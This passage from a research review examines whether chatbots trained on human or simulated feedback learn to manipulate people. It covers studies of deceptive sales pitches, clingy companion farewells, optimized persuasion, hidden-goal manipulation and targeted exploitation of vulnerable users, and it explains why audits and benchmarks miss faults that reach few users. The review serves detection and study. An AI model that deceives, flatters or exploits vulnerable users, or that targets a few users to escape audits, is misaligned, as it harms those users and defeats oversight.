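The increase in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024, and the increase in social media disinformation to about 32 more posts. The summary's social media figures all describe the same model, but its sales and election figures combine results from different models or methods. The sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, while the deception figure comes from Llama with text feedback, which increased sales by 5.9 points. In the elections task, the 4.9-point gain comes from Llama, while the figures for harmful content come from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points.

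A message counted as "disinformation" here if it contained any number that was not in the source. One post, for example, reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the source article's figure was at least 78. Such errors matter, but most people would expect "disinformation" to mean something worse.

### Which results hold up

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models beat the originals in every combination of task, model, method and audience, though Qwen's sales gains with the first audience were 0.1 and 0.5 points.

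The increases in harmful content were less consistent. Deceptive marketing and populist language increased in all eight combinations of model, method and audience. Disinformation in campaign statements rose by about a quarter with the first audience but did not rise on average with the second. Disinformation in social media posts rose in three of Qwen's four cases but fell in all four of Llama's, so the 188.6% increase is the least typical result.

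Deception probably also did little to win over the simulated buyers. After text feedback, GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of Llama's pitches as deceptive. Even if these pitches had won every choice instead of half, they would have contributed only 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. Something else, such as livelier writing, must explain most of the improvement, and the extra deception may be a side effect of a more enthusiastic style.

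Qwen's results also suggest that deception can increase without helping sales. After rejection fine-tuning, the share of its pitches that were deceptive rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its sales barely changed. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages. The second comparison would show how much of the increase came from the audience's preferences and how much from fine-tuning a model on its own writing.

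El and Zou tested one result on real people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and chose the pitch by the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated buyers had chosen this model's pitches 55.9% of the time. This is good evidence that skill at selling to simulated buyers can carry over to real ones. But at a deception rate of 2.6%, only about one of 49 pitches would be deceptive, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether people fall for the deception. El and Zou also acknowledge that real buyers can draw on outside knowledge and penalize false claims.

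### Do simulated people share real biases?

The first simulated audience in *Moloch's Bargain* was an unusual sample of the public. The same language model played all 20 members, using short biographies from a dialogue dataset. The published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou note that a simulated audience may favor text that resembles its own writing.

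Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared simulated users with the people they were meant to represent. They recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which, then ranked them. The researchers had fine-tuned two of them on the earlier ratings. They then gave GPT-4o each person's demographics and self-description and had it take that person's place in the same experiment.

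Overall, the simulated users ranked the four versions in the same order as the real people, but they were much worse at predicting individuals' favorites. GPT-4o picked a person's favorite 40% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time.

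Real and simulated users both preferred longer and more sycophantic responses, to about the same degree, which supports using simulated users to study sycophancy. But simulated users also strongly favored the version listed first, a bias that people lacked. They ranked the first version as best in 45% of trials and the last in only 7%, compared with 24% and 29% for people. If a model learned to exploit a bias like this during training, the resulting tactic might not work on people at all.

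Simulated users were also more sycophantic toward the chatbot than real people were, averaging 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.2. When either a real person or the chatbot became more sycophantic, the other tended to follow, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the chatbot tended to become less so. A simulation could therefore miss mutual flattery that would escalate with a real person. Simulated users were also much less varied than people, especially when discussing emotional well-being, the topic closest to therapy talk.

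These results come from GPT-4o given a simple description of each person, and Kirk and colleagues note that newer methods are considerably more advanced. Williams and colleagues mostly simulated users with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a weaker model than GPT-4o. A simulated user might give in too easily or resist where a person would not. *CogManip*, a 2026 manipulation benchmark that also relies on simulated users, warns that they may lack both the irrationality and the resistance of real people.

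*PRISM-X* also tested training on real feedback. The versions fine-tuned on people's ratings were more sycophantic than the others by 0.5 points on a 10-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend by 0.6 points. People rated conversations with more of either trait higher, even after the researchers accounted for length. Training on real ratings therefore moved the chatbot in the direction the simulations suggest, but only slightly. The experiment didn't measure harmful advice, and it used ratings people had already given to other models, whereas Williams and colleagues collected new ratings after every round.

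### Is a small minority enough?

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated ratings don't represent those of typical users. They argue that this matters little, because a model can learn in training to identify and target even a small minority of users who reward harmful responses. Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that people preferred sycophantic advice about their own conflicts, so some real users probably do give a thumbs-up to bad advice they want to hear.

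To learn to exploit such users, the chatbot needs some way to recognize them, and their ratings have to be consistent enough to learn from. The simulation guaranteed both. In the experiment with 2% of users vulnerable, the notes pointed to who they were, and these users consistently rewarded only encouragement of what they already wanted to do. Commercial chatbots with memory may well have similar notes. Real ratings are likely to be much less consistent, since someone who wants permission to drink tonight may be angry tomorrow that the chatbot gave it.

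The conversations were also short, with only one or two responses to rate. When the researchers trained on conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The study therefore provides little evidence about manipulation that builds up slowly, although the researchers expect such manipulation to become more effective with better training methods.

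Williams and colleagues cite the study by Wen and colleagues, in which human evaluators accepted more wrong answers from models after RL. This evidence is weaker now that Chandna and colleagues have found faults in how the study trained its models. Williams and colleagues did not run their own experiment on real users because it would have been very expensive and possibly unethical. Companies that tune chatbots on their customers' reactions already collect the kind of data such an experiment would have produced.

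## Chatbots tuned on real people for retention and persuasion

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company tuned a chatbot on its customers' behavior to get them to talk for longer and come back more often. The researchers used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is tiny by late-2026 standards, and first fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary conversation data made it dull.

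### Training on whether people stay

Chai trained its reward model on labels taken from users' actions, not from paid annotators. A reply counted as good if the user kept talking, didn't press the button for a different reply, or both. In the live app, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted score. In a 30-day test, the researchers compared new users who got this selection with new users who did not.

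| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would raise that to about 13.

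Rewarding continued conversation produced the longest chats but the smallest gain in return visits. Some replies may keep a person typing without making them want to come back. Each retention figure has an error margin of about 4.5 points, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk for longer when they find a chatbot captivating. They measured conversation length, return visits, ratings and requests for new replies, but not whether users felt better, felt lonelier or regretted the time. They showed that optimizing for retention works, but they didn't analyze what the winning replies had in common, so the study doesn't identify a tactic or a bias.

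Meta has since tuned chatbots for engagement on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also trained models on users' behavior and used two of them to help choose training examples. One predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and the other whether the user would give a thumbs-up. In week-long A/B tests between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new versions increased engagement relative to a baseline. The largest gains were 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth.

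Nie and colleagues tried to keep the model from winning through superficial features, for example by filtering out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis. The model also got much better at following instructions, which is an improvement for users who want a character to stay in character. The engagement figures can't be used to separate that kind of improvement from less welcome changes.

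OpenAI also trained on its customers' choices. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article quoted on a personal blog, reports that GPT-4o was popular largely because OpenAI trained it on head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on this training did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, so users must have preferred something else about them. The quoted passage doesn't establish whether that was clarity, warmth or flattery.

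### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how such chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative.

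The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, had a rate of 0%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint.

To find out whether these answers keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six fixed answers, five of them based on the apps' replies. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

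| Companion's answer | Average time spent afterward | Average messages sent afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered it | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
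| Plea that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times is so large partly because people sent so few messages after a neutral goodbye. Many of the extra messages were attempts to leave. In 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of people repeated that they were going, and 43% answered politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings.

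The hint worked by making people curious. Psychologists have long known that people want to close a gap in their knowledge once someone points it out, even if the missing information may be worthless. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint made participants more curious but no more likely to expect to enjoy continuing. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. This is good evidence that the tactic exploits a known tendency, although it took less than a minute and a half of someone's time. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, and people with a real reason to leave might be harder to delay.

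A company that monitored complaints would probably keep using the hint. A separate group of 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to quit the app. Role-played restraint raised their stated likelihood of quitting from 46 to 74 out of 100, while the hint had no significant effect. Luguri and Strahilevitz found a similar result when they offered people identity-theft protection. Mild dark patterns raised acceptance without provoking the strong backlash that aggressive ones did.

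These findings do not show that the apps learned the tactics. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from optimization, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. They interpret the absence of the tactics in Flourish as a sign that a company's aims matter, but Flourish is only one app, and its underlying model may also differ from those of the others.

The chatbots may also be imitating romantic fiction, which is common in language models' training data. A character who grabs the user's arm sounds like something from that genre. On three of the apps, the researchers also chose from popular characters, and on Character.ai users create these. A user may have written a clingy character that then became popular, in which case users' preferences would partly explain why the tactic appeared in the study.

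Chai had the lowest rate of these farewells among the five commercial apps, although it is the only company in the group known from its own paper to have trained on whether users keep talking. This is only weak evidence against the idea that retention training produces these farewells, because the audit took place about two years after that paper and the other companies may have trained on similar signals. A stronger test would compare farewells from the same model before and after retention training.

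### Wanting more and liking less

Over weeks, how long people keep talking to a chatbot can also diverge from how much they enjoy it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and shared made-up personal details. Participants chatted with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

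The researchers controlled this behavior by changing the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. They found a direction $v$ in that activity associated with relationship-seeking, and added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's normal activity and $\lambda$ sets the dose. The model behaves as usual when $\lambda$ is 0, is most relationship-seeking at +1 and is coldest at −1.

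After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with relationship-seeking versions felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people with cold versions.

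Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and addictions can involve wanting something more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in 23% of participants, including some who used cold versions. They estimate that the pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with relationship-seeking versions than with cold ones, or one additional person for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version.

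Sadness at the end of a conversation is also an indirect measure of wanting. It rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and the fixed schedule prevented them from showing wanting by using the chatbot more. The comparison of early and late ratings is more reliable. It suggests that a developer who asks for ratings after a single conversation will overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later.

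Appeal peaked at moderate warmth, at a $\lambda$ of about 0.5. The researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 behaves like their version at 0.28, so developers could still raise users' ratings by making models somewhat warmer. Across 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Either training on users' immediate reactions or deliberately writing friendlier personalities would produce such a trend. The experiment can't distinguish between these causes because the researchers set the level of warmth themselves.

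### Training a model to change minds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used optimization to select what the chatbot wrote. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

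The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. This is essentially Chai's method, with changed opinions as the goal instead of longer conversations.

In two Llama models, this selection increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no reliable effect. In commercial models, selection added only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar to offer much choice.

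With the reward model, the Llama models became more persuasive, but the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. Other changes came with larger drops in accuracy. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower.

The extra falsehoods were probably a side effect rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, its accuracy fell by another 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive.

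### Facts or psychological tricks

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight ways of instructing a model to persuade. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Two techniques drawn from psychology did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which political campaigners use in long, personal conversations. Giving the model personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points on average, and never more than one point.

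These results count against the idea that optimized persuasion works mainly by exploiting people's biases. If it did, methods aimed at a listener's values or personal circumstances should have been more persuasive than presenting many facts. Changing one's mind after hearing relevant evidence is also sound judgment.

But the number of facts doesn't explain everything. When the researchers compared instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. Selection by the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' arguments. At that rate, the additional claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain. The rate may not apply to selection, but the selected replies probably differed in other ways too, and some of those differences could involve a cognitive bias.

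It's also unclear whether the claims persuade people by informing them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. The models changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it.

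Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that someone had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little evidence, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only the last explanation resembles a bias. A careful listener would discount a long list from an advocate who never mentions the other side, but these experiments don't show how much people did.

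In a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Opinions formed with little thought tend to fade quickly, so if the models had relied more on superficial cues than people did, they should have lost a larger share of their effect. They lost a smaller share, but so little of either effect remained that the comparison is weak.

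The models' advantage extended to charitable donations. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The researchers instructed these models to persuade but did not train them to, so the results measure what a capable model can do on request.

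### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about a chosen topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested persuasion in everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot that could search the web, write code and help with ordinary tasks. The trial included 3,160 American voters. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the participant's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally. Another group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

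The covert version shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the open conversation. When the researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, the covert version shifted votes by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The error range for the covert effect on votes runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect could be zero.

The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and added features that encouraged talk about the economy. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Adjusting for people who never received an argument doubles the estimated effect, but only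 to 0.068 standard deviations.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert argument could have come weeks before the final survey. The covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to argue in the day before that survey. This figure is less reliable, because people's own behavior determined who was in that group, but it suggests that part of the covert effect faded.

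Users were slightly more likely to see the covert chatbot as biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues also replayed opening messages from the covert conversations to a chatbot instructed to persuade openly. A publicly available reward model, used as a proxy for users' preferences, scored the open replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert ones. Training for approval might therefore push a chatbot with a political agenda toward covert persuasion, which was much less effective than open persuasion in this trial.

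The trial changed only the chatbot's instructions, so a model trained for covert persuasion might have a larger effect. But the researchers chose basic income because few people have firm opinions about it, and they expect smaller effects on more familiar and divisive issues.

### Chatbots told to manipulate

In some experiments, researchers instruct a model to act against the user's interests. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again. One version tried to help, another had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

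In the personal conflicts, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking to the helpful chatbot, 42.3% after talking to the one with only the hidden goal, and 41.5% after talking to the one that also had the tactics. In the purchases, both manipulative versions led to harmful switches in about 60% of cases. The helpful chatbot's rate is 35.8% in the paper's abstract but 28.3% in its results. The difference is large with either figure, but participants did not risk real money.

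The list of tactics made little difference, which fits the poor results for psychological techniques in political persuasion. Such tactics may still work, because a model with a hidden goal may use them without a list.

Sabour and colleagues show that people are susceptible to a chatbot told to mislead them. The researchers gave the chatbot that goal in its instructions and did not train it on participants' choices, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot would learn to mislead people.

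The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues compared two kinds of instruction. Some participants talked to a Gemini 3 Pro model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to one that had the hidden goal but was told not to deceive. Any manipulation by the second model came from its earlier training rather than its instructions. But that training included both human writing and human feedback, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

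## How exploitation is detected

Experiments that tell a chatbot to mislead people show what people will fall for, but not whether a system learned to exploit a bias without being told to. Researchers use several methods to test for that, which show quite different things.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | Scripted behavior, such as a copy of someone's viewing history | What a recommender offers in response | A bot has no wishes, so it can't regret anything |
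| Two rankings for one user | A ranked feed and a baseline from the same moment | The difference in content, and the user's opinion of it | Misses slow effects; can't separate what a model learned from weights that engineers chose |
| Randomized field experiment | Two or more versions, and a random draw for each user | The effect on behavior or attitudes | Slow and costly; often leaves the mechanism unclear |
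| Before-and-after comparison | Copies of one model from different stages of training | The change that came with training | Outsiders rarely get the copies; developers often change several things at once |
| Matched answers | Pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature | Whether a reward model favors that feature | Shows an incentive, which the trained model may not act on |
| Behavioral benchmark | Fixed prompts or simulated conversations | How often a model shows a behavior | Depends heavily on the prompts and the judge |
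| Analysis of conversations | Logs of real use | How common a behavior is, and what goes with it | Can't separate cause from effect; rarely shows what the user did next |
| Inspection of internals | A model's weights and internal activity | Internal patterns that accompany a behavior | Needs deep access; one pattern can have several meanings |
| Leaked or compelled documents | Memos, test results, court filings | What a company measured, knew and decided | Someone chose the selection; no memo describes a tactic that nobody noticed |

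A bot can follow a rule through hundreds of videos, which few people would agree to do. But only a person can say whether a post was welcome, and the Twitter audit could ask its participants this. Comparing matched answers can reveal a bad incentive before anyone trains a model on it.

Internal company documents sometimes describe better experiments than outsiders could run. For example, Amazon tested clearer sign-up pages on its customers, and the public learned the results only because the FTC sued.

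### Before and after training

Showing that an AI system learned to exploit a bias requires evidence that optimization increased its use of the tactic. An auditor who finds that a chatbot flatters people in 40% of conversations can't tell from that rate alone whether the flattery came from the model's initial training text, example answers, a hidden instruction to be encouraging, or training on users' ratings.

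Testing the same model before and after training on people's ratings helps show whether that training made it flatter people more. If it flattered people 25% of the time before and 40% after, something in the training probably added the 15 points. The cause still might not be the ratings, because almost any further training can shift a model's habits. To check, an experimenter could train a third copy for just as long on shuffled ratings, which carry no information about what people liked. If that copy flatters people 30% of the time, then 5 of the 15 points come from the extra training and 10 from people's reactions.

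A dose comparison varies how hard the system optimizes. Shapira and colleagues did this by picking the best answer from larger and larger sets. Sycophancy rose where the reward favored agreement and fell where it didn't, a pattern unlikely to be a coincidence. Comparing only two doses can mislead. In the worked example about charming answers, light training reduced agreement and stronger training increased it. The comparison also has to vary optimization, whereas the experiment by Kirk and colleagues varied warmth.

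The training target also matters. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability. The training clearly caused the change, but as a side effect of the researchers' deliberate choice to target warmth, and no user's reaction rewarded the change.

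Most audits examine only the finished system. The study of companion apps' farewells, for example, measured how often each app resisted a goodbye but couldn't establish why. The system tested may also differ slightly from the one people use. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), researchers almost never test the chat interface, and instead use the developer programming interface. That study used both interfaces to run 56 conversations of 20 turns with two versions of ChatGPT.

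OpenAI had the access that outsiders lack when it updated GPT-4o, and still missed the warning signs because it wasn't measuring sycophancy.

### Asking people what they wanted

Comparing a system before and after optimization can show that a tactic became more common, but not that it left people worse off by their own standards. Researchers have to ask people whether it did, and the answers depend on when they ask.

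The easiest time to ask people what they want is while they are using the system. The Twitter audit asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. If people keep clicking on what they say they don't want, their clicks are a poor guide to their satisfaction. But people tend to give respectable answers to such questions. A more serious problem is that a misled person may be sincerely pleased. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, point out that participants in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues rated advisers with a hidden agenda as helpful. Asking whether people noticed any manipulation doesn't solve this, because people can notice it without resisting it. Users who recognize a manipulative design still report that it influenced them, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026).

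Asking users later whether they regret a choice gives its appeal time to wear off. But users who have left a service seldom answer its surveys, and those who never discover that they were deceived won't regret it.

Regret also needs a baseline, since people regret some purchases from honest shops. Suppose a plain page and an optimized page get the same number of visitors. 100 people buy from the plain page and 10 regret it, while 150 buy from the optimized page and 35 regret it. The regret rate rises from 10% to 23%, but the added sales and regrets are more informative. The optimized page added 50 sales and 25 regrets, so if the people who would have bought anyway feel the same about their purchase on either page, buyers regret half of the extra sales.

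Hindsight ratings are ratings people give after seeing the consequences of a response. A traveler may give a chatbot full marks for saying a hotel is booked, but would give it none after arriving to find no reservation. The consequences may take months to appear, and if a developer uses a model to predict them, the model's mistakes affect the ratings. People also judge sound advice harshly when it happens to turn out badly, which psychologists call outcome bias, so training on hindsight ratings could reward luck or excessive caution.

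None of these measures would catch a system that slowly changed what people want and then supplied it.

### DarkBench

Benchmarks are popular partly because they need only a finished model. The best-known one on manipulative chatbots is *DarkBench* (2025). Kran, Nguyen and colleagues wrote sample prompts by hand, had language models generate more, and reviewed the results. They gave the final 660 prompts to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three of the 14 also judged all 9,240 responses, including their own. The table shows how often each judge found manipulative behavior.

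| Category | What the prompts ask for | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking (altering the meaning of a text) | A rewording or summary of an opinion | 49% | 66% | 79% |
| User retention | Friendship or comfort | 49% | 73% | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Harmful text | 56% | 50% | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization (posing as a person) | The model's feelings or experiences | 18% | 40% | 35% |
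| Brand bias | A comparison of chatbots | 15% | 19% | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with a dubious theory | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| Average | | 32% | 43% | 48% |

The widely quoted figure of 48% comes from using GPT-4o as the judge. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, it would have been 32%. Comparisons between models depend less on the choice of judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average with every judge, including the two from other companies, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest or tied for the highest.

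Three people also labeled 1,680 responses, and the judges agreed with them 86–89% of the time. Much of that agreement comes from responses where the behavior is plainly absent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was at least 0.90 for harmful generation but only 0.42–0.56 for sneaking, the category with the highest headline rate.

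Few of these behaviors are clear cases of exploiting a bias. In one user-retention prompt, the user wants a nice person to talk to every day, and a model that agrees is giving them what they asked for. A user who requests a harmful essay and receives one hasn't been manipulated. The prompts also invite the behavior, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. Kran and colleagues conclude that companies explicitly designed some models to favor their own products, but the benchmark records only answers, and a model could also have learned that preference from its training text.

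*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to ten categories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. It covered nearly 40 models, with three judges voting on the responses. The average rate was 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. User retention was still above 70%, while anthropomorphization fell below 5%. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning had the lowest rates (18% in Chinese and 12% in English), and Gemma 3 27B had the highest (37% and 44%).

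GPT-4o averaged 55% on the first benchmark and 20–23% on the second, while Llama 3 70B fell from 61% to 30–32%. These drops came from changes in the prompts, categories and judges, not from improvements in the chatbots. Liu and colleagues also excluded responses in which a model refused on safety grounds.

Single prompts can't reveal tactics that take several turns, as *CogManip* also stresses. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) used conversations of up to six turns, in which Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and tried to make the model fail. They tested ten recent models on 809 criteria in 48,540 conversations. On the criteria for harmful behavior, the models avoided the behavior only 53.1% of the time. In 83.3% of the cases that a panel of experts checked, most of the experts agreed with the automated judge. Like the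 other benchmarks, this one measures how models behave, not how their behavior affects people.

AI judges may be weakest at detecting the kind of text that matters most here, text that undermines a reader's autonomy. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif and Rosales Laguan, 2025) found that GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 70B, all now old models, were consistently poor at detecting it.

### A fault that reaches few users

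Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that misled 2% of its simulated users and looked normal on standard tests. A little arithmetic shows why such a fault is hard to see. If a chatbot targets 2% of its users and behaves badly in 80% of their chats, and everyone chats equally often, then 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6% of all chats are bad. The chance that a random sample of 100 chats contains at least one of them is

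$$1 - (1 - 0.016)^{100} \approx 0.80$$

The sample will typically contain only one or two bad chats, which a reviewer could easily take for ordinary slips. If good chats score 8 out of 10 and bad ones score 2, the average drops only from 8 to 7.9, and two samples from the same chatbot could differ by more than that by chance.

An automated judge can read far more than 100 chats, but its errors distort the results. If a judge catches 80% of bad chats, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags about 6% of chats overall, roughly four in five of its flags are false alarms.

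Sampling by user group makes targeting easier to detect. In 100 chats with targeted users, about 80 are bad and the same judge would flag 65, compared with 5 flagged in 100 chats with everyone else. An auditor won't have a list of the targeted users, but a crude marker can be enough. Suppose 5% of users mention loneliness, and this group includes half of the users the chatbot targets. One in five users in the group is then a target, so 16% of the group's chats are bad, compared with 0.8% of other users' chats. Reading several chats from each person also helps, since eight bad chats out of ten are hard to attribute to chance.

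Jiang and colleagues built this kind of comparison into a test of customer-service assistants. They first recorded which of two options a model recommended, then told it to promote the other one. The customer's message contained either a vulnerability, such as being very short of money, or a matching sentence that stated the opposite. Let $e$ be the share of replies that use the customer's situation as a reason to take the promoted option. The targeting effect is

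$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

The second bracket removes the sales goal's general effect on customers. Across nine open models, the remaining effect was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 for anxious ones. It was −3.4 for customers who said they knew little about the subject, so an auditor who looked for exploitation only among novices would have missed it. Of the 15 models in the study, only GPT-6.1 Sol almost never pushed the hidden goal.

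The researchers gave these assistants their goal, so the assistants learned nothing from customers. But the same study design would work on an assistant that a company had tuned on its sales.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to detect the tactic from the conversation alone, as a regulator reading complaints would have to. Detectors trained to recognize exploitative replies did so with 79% accuracy, while general-purpose models averaged 62% at best. It was harder to tell whether the company's instructions had caused a sales push. When the assistant had orders to hide its goal, detectors had an AUROC of 53%. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing scores 50%. Training the detectors on several styles of instruction raised their AUROC to 84%.

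Comparing how models treat different groups of users requires enough conversations with each group. On average, the models in ImpactBench behaved better with simulated teenagers than with simulated adults, but on some criteria the pattern reversed. For example, models were 20 percentage points less likely to give teenagers emotional support without encouraging dependence. However, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested each criterion with three scenarios on each of ten models, or 30 conversations per age group. A gap of 20 points is therefore a difference of six conversations, and among 809 criteria some gaps of that size will appear by chance.

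### Anthropic's auditing game

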